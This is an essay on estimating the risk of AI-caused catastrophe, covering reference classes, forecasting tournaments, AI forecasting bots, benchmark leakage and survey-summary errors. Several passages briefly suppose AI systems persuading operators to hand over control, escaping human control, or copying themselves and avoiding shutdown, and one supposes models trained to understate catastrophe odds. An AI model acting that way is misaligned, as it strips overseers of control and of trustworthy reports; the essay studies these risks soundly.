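An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. There is never one correct class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice matters more in politics. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which a forecaster could have compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

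People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction caused by AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main uncertainties are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it, and that none of these cases helps anyone judge either.

Even a large record of past events is little help in estimating the probability of an event far more extreme than any in it. The blogger titotal gives an example from terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that deadlier attacks are rarer, following a power law. Extrapolating to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years.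 But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation has to cover another seven. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during those 50 years. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

### Models

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. titotal notes that even for asteroids, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that people would manage to deflect one.

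Models used to forecast AI have much less to build on. Several assume that a human-level system needs about as many computations as the human brain, and then make further assumptions about how many the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the physics of asteroids. The approach also doesn't address loss of control over AI.

Another kind of model divides the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI breaks its argument into a series of premises, and Good Judgment's superforecasters gave forecasts on them in 2023. Readers of such a forecast can see which step they disagree with, but errors in the steps compound. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver assumed six stages with a 50% chance of surviving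 each, or 0.5⁶ = 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown strengths that will help in the later ones. With an 80% chance at each stage, the result is 26%.

The method can also make estimates too high. A forecaster who won't put any of six steps below 50% can't get an answer below about 1.6%, however unlikely the catastrophe is.

### Judgment and track records

Without past cases or a good model, forecasters have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations XPT participants wrote for their forecasts were the kind of speculation anyone might offer. For example, AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge in these hunches that would make them more credible than other people's.

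Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's probabilities for rare events, because overestimating them hardly affects the record. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to reliably beat the second on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

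These numbers are so large mainly because the two people forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough on the log score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Large errors are easier to catch. If someone correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens, so seeing none is evidence of overestimation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates undetectable. The problem of reference classes remains, though, because forecasts of 300 rare events in banking or medicine would be weak evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting extinction.

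They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In AI safety circles, stating a high "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment. Pooling forecasts wouldn't correct a bias that most forecasters share.

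Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the log score adds to the pressure against very low forecasts, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. They conclude that uncertain forecasters should report the high end of their range. But they concede in a footnote that the best report is the mean. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should report 0.505%. This is the person's overall probability of the event, so reporting it is not a distortion.

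### The case for giving a number

A Metaculus employee, who has a professional interest in the usefulness of forecasts, argued in a 2024 reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same judgments and merely hide them. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about probabilities but is too vague to score later.

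Words such as "optimist" are vague. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They take the episode as evidence that quantifying the risk doesn't help, because people interpret the same number so differently. But without Khan's number, nobody would have known how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

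Numbers also let people check an argument for consistency, and the Metaculus employee's reply contains an accidental example. The employee imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These views would have sounded reasonable in words, but the figures contradict each other. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate.

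Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, makes a more modest case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He wants forecasts that researchers can track over time, to see how beliefs about the dangers change and which policies people expect to work. For that purpose, a change in the numbers would be the most useful result of repeating the XPT, though Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the XPT because a repeat might produce different numbers.

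Risk analysts in other fields have long worked with experts' probabilities. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on ice sheets and rising seas, points out that studies of nuclear safety, earthquakes and volcanoes have always had too little data and untested models. It calls "deep uncertainty" a fig leaf for a return to unstructured guessing. The methods it defends include testing experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who do well, but nobody has found test questions that closely resemble extinction from AI. Tetlock and his co-authors similarly acknowledged in 2022 that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

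Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses extreme risks, argues that the bar for taking such warnings seriously should be low. Someone who accepts both positions could favour funding safety research but oppose a ban. But one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could know that restrictions would make the risk worse if it is so hard to estimate. They promise to make that argument in a later instalment.

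The other disputed premise is that skill at forecasting AI's near future carries over to forecasting its long-term dangers. The Metaculus employee would put less trust in people who dismiss those dangers if AI's progress has repeatedly surprised them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones, but they don't extend this to forecasts of extinction.

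### What the XPT found

The XPT partly tested this premise. In 2022, its median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and its median AI expert gave 3%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, the top quarter gave 1% or more, while the bottom quarter gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on a chart.

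The Forecasting Research Institute later compared the participants' views on long-run risk with their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the long-run forecasts of either the participants most worried about AI or those least worried. Skill at short-run forecasting could still carry over to long-run forecasting. The two groups agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range questions, so the outcomes of such questions can't provide much evidence for either group's views.

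Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, moved neither side materially. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence neutrally. They suggest it makes more sense if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where they would never be embarrassed by the result. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts only at long range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

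At least part of the pattern has a more charitable explanation. Anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100.

The format probably didn't help participants resolve their disagreements. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow exchanges of written comments among a dozen or so mostly anonymous users. One had wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which could explain some of the gap between the groups.

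People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Knowledge of AI can't explain that pattern, so a general sense of how fragile the world is probably affects all of these estimates.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive debate, called an adversarial collaboration, among 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group had 11 experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

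Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

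Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and would change people's minds. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

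Even such an alarming discovery would leave much of the gap between the two groups in place, because a "yes" would make both more worried. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured by a "no", because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. If they are coherent forecasters, they must therefore become more worried after a "yes".

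At least half the participants in each group had a question that was 5–10% as informative as an oracle that could tell them whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two separate questions, one for each kind of participant:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event in the question happens | 20% | 20% |
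| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.4% |

These two people would nearly agree if both events happened, but each thinks their event has only a one-in-five chance. The more likely outcome, that neither event happens, would move them slightly further apart.

The groups also differed in which questions they found most informative. The concerned group's top questions mostly dealt with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' top questions dealt with lethal technologies and with AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. AI's near-term effects on the economy were not a strong crux. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because they trusted their peers to notice important news.

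Timing accounts for more of the disagreement than any of these questions. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median forecasts of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

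Someone who forecasts 0.12% by 2100 can still think AI is very dangerous in the long run. Several sceptics called even a 1% risk high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to begin by observing that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that forecasters choose a reference class by intuition, and neither group found a compelling reason to switch during eight weeks of discussion.

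### Averaging numbers that differ a billionfold

Forecasters disagree more than the gap between 0.38% and 3% suggests. titotal shows that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Part of the reason is that a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 20 billion and anything below 10,000, but no such common knowledge limits a guess about extinction. People may also overestimate rare events because they want to sound modest. In an example from titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a major eruption in the next 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

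The wording of the question can matter even more. When FRI showed the college graduates the odds of other rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage, their median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Nobody can tell which change had the larger effect. One FRI employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, and that seems likely. But even a thousandth of the effect would change an estimate by a factor of 600.

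When answers are this far apart, the choice of average largely decides the headline. Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction this century:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Alice | 0.0001% |
| Brian | 0.01% |
| Carol | 0.1% |
| David | 2% |
| Emma | 30% |

The mean is 6.4% and the median is 0.1%, so a newspaper could correctly report the group's estimate of the chance of extinction as either 1 in 16 or 1 in 1,000. Emma's estimate accounts for 93% of the mean. If she lowers it to 10%, the mean falls to 2.4% and the median stays the same. If Carol raises hers to 1%, the median rises tenfold and the mean barely changes. Alice could lower hers to one in a trillion without noticeably affecting either.

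The median makes sense if Emma's estimate is probably a mistake, so whoever publishes one of these figures has made a judgment about her.

### What a single figure leaves out

Two people who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% may have different disasters in mind. One might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, and the other that an AI system will escape human control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help with the first danger but do little about the second. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements by whether the premise in dispute is definitional, factual, causal or moral. People can give the same probability while disagreeing about all four kinds of premise.

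Forecasts of a specific danger are easier to revise in light of new evidence than a general p(doom). In a study of biological risk from language models, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, most respondents thought AI was years away from a capability it had reportedly already reached. A reader with only a general p(doom) couldn't tell whether this news should change it, but someone whose estimate of biological risk depended on that capability would know to update.

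Forecasters also have to assume something about how governments and companies will respond, and they rarely say what they assumed. Suppose AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took precautions. A forecaster thinks governments are 90% likely to act and that acting would cut the risk to 2%. The forecast is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If ministers read this figure, decide the danger is small and do nothing, the risk is 10%. The three concerned participants who lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to pay attention were allowing for this kind of response.

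A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that analysts can avoid this problem with asteroids by leaving human action out of the estimate. AI has no such baseline, because the danger exists only if people build the systems. Companies already work on keeping those systems under control because customers want products that follow instructions, so a forecast that assumed no precautions would describe a world that nobody expects.

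The figure also doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. An engineer who has seen 10 failures in 1,000 rocket launches puts the chance of failure at 1%. Another engineer, with a new type of rocket and almost no evidence, might also say 1%. If the next launch fails, the first engineer's estimate will rise to about 1.1%. The second engineer's could easily rise to 10%, which would happen if the original 1% had only the weight of 10 launches behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on this difference, and argue that forecasts of extinction from AI lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely.

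A forecaster can express a weakly held probability as a range, such as 0.01% to 10%, and the range can still guide a decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The measure is worth $80 billion at the bottom of the range and $80 trillion at the top. If it costs $20 billion, it is worthwhile anywhere in the range, so the government doesn't need to know which estimate is right. If it costs $5 trillion, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.6%, and the forecasts can't show whether it is.

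This calculation depends on some confidence in the bottom of the range. If the lowest plausible probability is one in a trillion, even the $20 billion measure fails at that end. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* likewise argues that before acting on an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, people need a confident lower limit for the probability and need to look for other dangers that would score as high.

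Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. In this example, those are measures cheap enough, or useful enough in other ways, to make sense at the lowest probability in the range. The reader who asked how they could be so sure about restrictions wanted policies to make sense at the highest probability too. If the risk is 10%, a government that took only cheap measures could leave most of it in place.

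## Forecasts about AI made by AI systems

Governments no longer have to hire people to estimate the probability of a danger from AI. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch's program produces a forecast in about ten minutes and costs a few dollars, far less than a team of superforecasters. Anyone can ask it about an obscure regulation, or about AI in 2040, and get a probability with reasons.

Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The startup Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector, and has worked for the British government. Automated forecasters are becoming intermediaries, but nearly all the evidence of their skill comes from questions that resolve within months.

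### How an automated forecaster works

The program starts by gathering evidence. Metaculus runs 65 simple bots that gather it in one step. Each gives a language model the question, its resolution criteria, the date and a summary of recent news. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time".

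Stronger systems divide forecasting into separate tasks. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. FutureSearch gave a forecast of 7% for Astral Codex Ten's question about respiratory infections, citing 212 sources at a cost of $8. Preseen's program gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

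Developers run the models several times and pool the answers, because the same model can give a different answer each time.

Many developers then adjust the result using past questions with known answers. A common method is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the developer chooses a and b to fit the past results. If a is zero and b is above one, this is the same as extremizing. If the bot's 90% forecasts come true only 85% of the time, a b of about 0.8 corrects them. Metaculus staff found that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

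FutureSearch has also automated the writing and settling of questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's programs turned news articles and company forecasts into 1,499 questions and settled them a few months later. An expert who checked 100 of the answers found four errors. The researchers estimate that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Although the researchers work for FutureSearch, the method is a promising way to ask hundreds of small questions about AI's near future, which would cost far more with human writers.

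### ForecastBench

FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a platform run by the research organisation RAND. A program generates the other half from databases on topics such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

FRI still measures AI systems against forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024 on a single set of questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. A reader objected that FRI was comparing one model with the median of a crowd. That objection is weaker now that the leading systems pool several models.

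In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. AI systems had matched them on the database questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on the market questions. FRI considers the market questions a better test in some ways, because many require judgment about one-off events. The database questions reward looking up figures and base rates, which language models do well.

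The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.10 when the market scores 0.12 gets −0.02, and one who scores 0.06 when the market scores 0.05 gets +0.01. The first forecaster ranks higher despite a worse raw score because their questions were harder.

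*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated these scores as of 11 August. The superforecasters had beaten the market by 0.0173 and Cassi's system had beaten it by 0.0220. However, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and the 95% interval for their margin ran from 0.0016 to 0.0354. FRI's own test couldn't distinguish Cassi's system from the superforecasters, which is consistent with parity or a modest advantage for either side.

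The adjustment also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If automated traders have made prices more accurate since then, the comparison understates the skill of the newer AI systems.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with people's forecasts from two years earlier. It also pointed out in April that one of ForecastBench's leaderboards scores only the database questions. By July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, but citing that number alone would exaggerate how many systems had caught up on questions that require judgment.

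It also objects that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw prices too. The table gives Dominus's figures for market questions on FRI's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score |
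|---|---|
| FRI's simple models without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's simple models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Dominus found none that reliably beat the market price after allowing for the number of tests. Few questions about AI catastrophe have a market price worth copying, so ForecastBench's market scores probably overstate how well most systems would do on those questions.

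### Bots against professionals

Metaculus compares bots with its own Pro Forecasters on the same live questions, so it doesn't have to adjust for difficulty. In the spring of 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions in the bot tournament, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then pooled each team's forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's score in all six contests. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

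| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave roughly 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did. A score of −0.3 means a difference of less than 1%. The Pros' lead in the last two contests could easily be luck.

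In the spring, nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot, and four did so in the summer. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. The median of all 274 summer bots did much worse against the Pros, scoring −12.1.

On September 5, 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots finished second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a 15% chance that a bot would win that cup.

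The cup is a weaker test than the contests with the Pros because anyone can enter and luck matters a lot. Only two of the spring's ten best human entrants were in the top ten again partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, claimed that specialised AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The live results suggest that the best systems roughly equal the Pros, who kept a tiny lead in both 2026 contests. Alexander put ordinary chatbots about six months behind the specialised systems, so an official who asks a chatbot shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

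### When the answer leaks into the test

Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from retrospective tests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Developers like these tests because they don't have to wait for results. In a May 2026 review, Metaculus staff said they didn't trust such tests to show that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters, mainly because the answers can leak to the model.

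A model may have learned the outcome in training, since its knowledge doesn't always stop at the cutoff date its developer gives. Telling it to pretend not to know doesn't reliably help. Searches can also reveal the outcome. Suppose a model is asked to forecast, as if it were March, whether a minister will resign by June. A search for older articles may return a March page that its publisher updated in July, or one with a sidebar about the new minister.

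Small leaks of later information into search results matter when scores are close. In one retrospective test, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111 (lower is better). If a forecaster would have scored 0.111 without leaks, learning the answers to 3% of the questions would lower that to 0.108. The developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a program read 20 results per question and leaks were independent, about 28% of questions would have at least one, although many leaks wouldn't reveal the answer. Metaculus staff thought these developers had handled the problem best among those claiming similar results.

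Developers can also mislead themselves by repeatedly changing a bot and retesting it on the same set of past questions until its score improves. Some of the changes they keep will have helped only by chance on those questions.

Bosse and colleagues avoided most search leaks by saving their web search results in October 2025, before most of the answers were known. They could then give the same results to a model released later. Saving search results doesn't prevent leaks from training data, so the safest test is still to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do.

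Retrospective tests are especially unreliable for questions about AI progress. A model trained in 2025 can't forecast how well AI will do at mathematics as if it were still 2022, because its training data includes many articles about later AI systems.

### Conditional and causal questions

Ministers deciding on AI policy need to know what would happen if they acted, but automated forecasters have been weak on such conditional questions. Alexander reports that FRI tested these forecasters about a year before his November article and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to at FRI thought the automated forecasters were still behind the best superforecasters but wouldn't say how they compared with an average smart person. FRI was preparing a new test.

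Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a minister. In this invented example, governments may pause the training of large AI systems, and are much more likely to do so after an alarming accident:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 2% |

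A pause halves the risk whether or not an accident has happened. But most pauses follow an accident, when the risk is already high, so the correct forecast is 8.2% conditional on a pause and 2.9% conditional on no pause. A minister who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that pausing nearly triples the risk.

The causal question is what the risk would be with or without a government pause, regardless of what had happened first. The risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% with a pause and 5.6% without one.

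Nobody can settle the causal question by observation, because governments will either pause or not, and only one of those outcomes will happen. In July, Alexander suggested asking an AI forecaster for the causal answer. The experts he later consulted were unenthusiastic about that but suggested splitting the question into cases, as the table does. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 cases, far too many for people but manageable for a program. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works.

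FRI is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the results differ. They therefore learn the decision's actual effect, which they can never know for a real policy. The test won't show whether a forecaster can choose the right variables for AI policy. A program that handles conditional questions badly could also still make errors in all 1,024 cases.

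### AI progress and the long run

The Metaculus contests and the cup cover events a few months away at most. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

Forecasting habits that work over a few months can fail over decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think, which Metaculus advises in its bots' prompt. If a situation has a 2% chance of changing each month, a forecast of no change has a 94% chance of being right over three months but less than a 1% chance over 20 years.

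According to Alexander, automated forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, as have the best human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, both gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. This will be another underestimate if OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof holds up. The advice to favour the status quo may contribute to the underestimates, though commercial forecasters write their own prompts, which may not include it.

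Alexander asked FRI's staff whether a user could fix this by telling a model to assume the fast timelines of a group such as the AI Futures Project. They said it doesn't work, because the model then gives higher probabilities for everything related to AI. Someone who really expected superhuman AI by 2030 would raise some forecasts and lower others. They might raise the chance that a company automates its research by 2028, but lower the chance that it employs more human programmers in 2029 than today. Alexander reported the staff's answer without data, so readers can't judge how large the problem is.

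Alexander also asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. Alexander's movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside the range where these systems are reliable. He may be right, and the evidence from short-range contests can't settle it, but he admits that he rejected the first forecasts that seriously challenged his views.

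### The same models, from the companies in question

The agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen would be more reassuring if their forecasts were independent. In a survey described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten best respondents outside Metaculus all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. They gave the models different news and instructions, but any mistaken assumptions built into the models could affect all their forecasts. If ten forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.8, their pooled forecast would be about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. The true correlation for questions about AI timelines is unknown.

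Bosse and colleagues found a related problem when they used AI to settle questions. Three programs, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on the answers to 1,368 of the 1,499 questions. None of the three would have cancelled any question, although the expert found three that needed cancelling in a sample of 100. The researchers used a model from Anthropic only when the first three disagreed, and it cancelled five questions. Agreement among copies of one model was therefore poor evidence that a question was sound. Some developers include models from different companies for this reason, but those models learn from much of the same text.

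The companies that make these models are also the ones whose progress people want to forecast. Their models' forecasts could therefore have the same bias that officials consult third parties to avoid. A company could train its model to give low probabilities of catastrophe or optimistic dates for its own products, though there is no evidence here that any company has done so. The bias could also be accidental, since companies train their models to sound neutral on controversial subjects, and a model might learn to avoid alarming numbers. Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts that depend on systems controlled by the world's largest companies.

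An intermediary could check for favouritism by asking models from several companies the same questions about each company. If each model was unusually optimistic about its own maker, the intermediary could correct for that. But this comparison can't reveal a bias that all the companies share, such as an interest in making AI seem safe enough to leave unregulated.

Model updates would also make it hard to track AI timelines. If an automated forecast of AGI moves from 2040 to 2035 in the month its developer switches models, readers can't tell whether the news or the new model changed the date. The developer could run the old and new models on the same day's news and publish both dates.

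## From survey to headline, and who answers for errors

Most people who use a forecast read one sentence in a summary, or a news report based on it, and never see the question behind it. A careless summary can therefore mislead far more people than a careless answer. FRI has had two public disputes over how it summarised LEAP, one about a question it had described wrongly and one about an accurate summary that left out most of the forecasters' doubts.

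### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "moderate" one, it is an effective collaborator in creative, corporate and technical work. In the "rapid" one, it can surpass the best human workers, compress years of research into days, weeks or months, and write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. FRI published the results that November. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

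But FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Similarly, a candidate whom a pollster expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Someone who is sure that rapid progress won't happen, but expects 23% of the panel to say it did, would answer 23%. So would someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way.

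titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that FRI had mixed up. The main text reported the probability of rapid progress. A footnote described the probability that the panelists would choose "rapid". The survey had asked for the percentage of panelists who would choose it.

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to choose it otherwise. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

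0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

For the question FRI really asked, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13 would choose it otherwise. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. FRI uses squared error, which rewards reporting the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21 people. Absolute error would reward reporting the median, 13 people. (The post gives 20 and 11, which don't follow from its own inputs.)

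| Question | The same expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (squared error) | 37% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (absolute error) | 23% |

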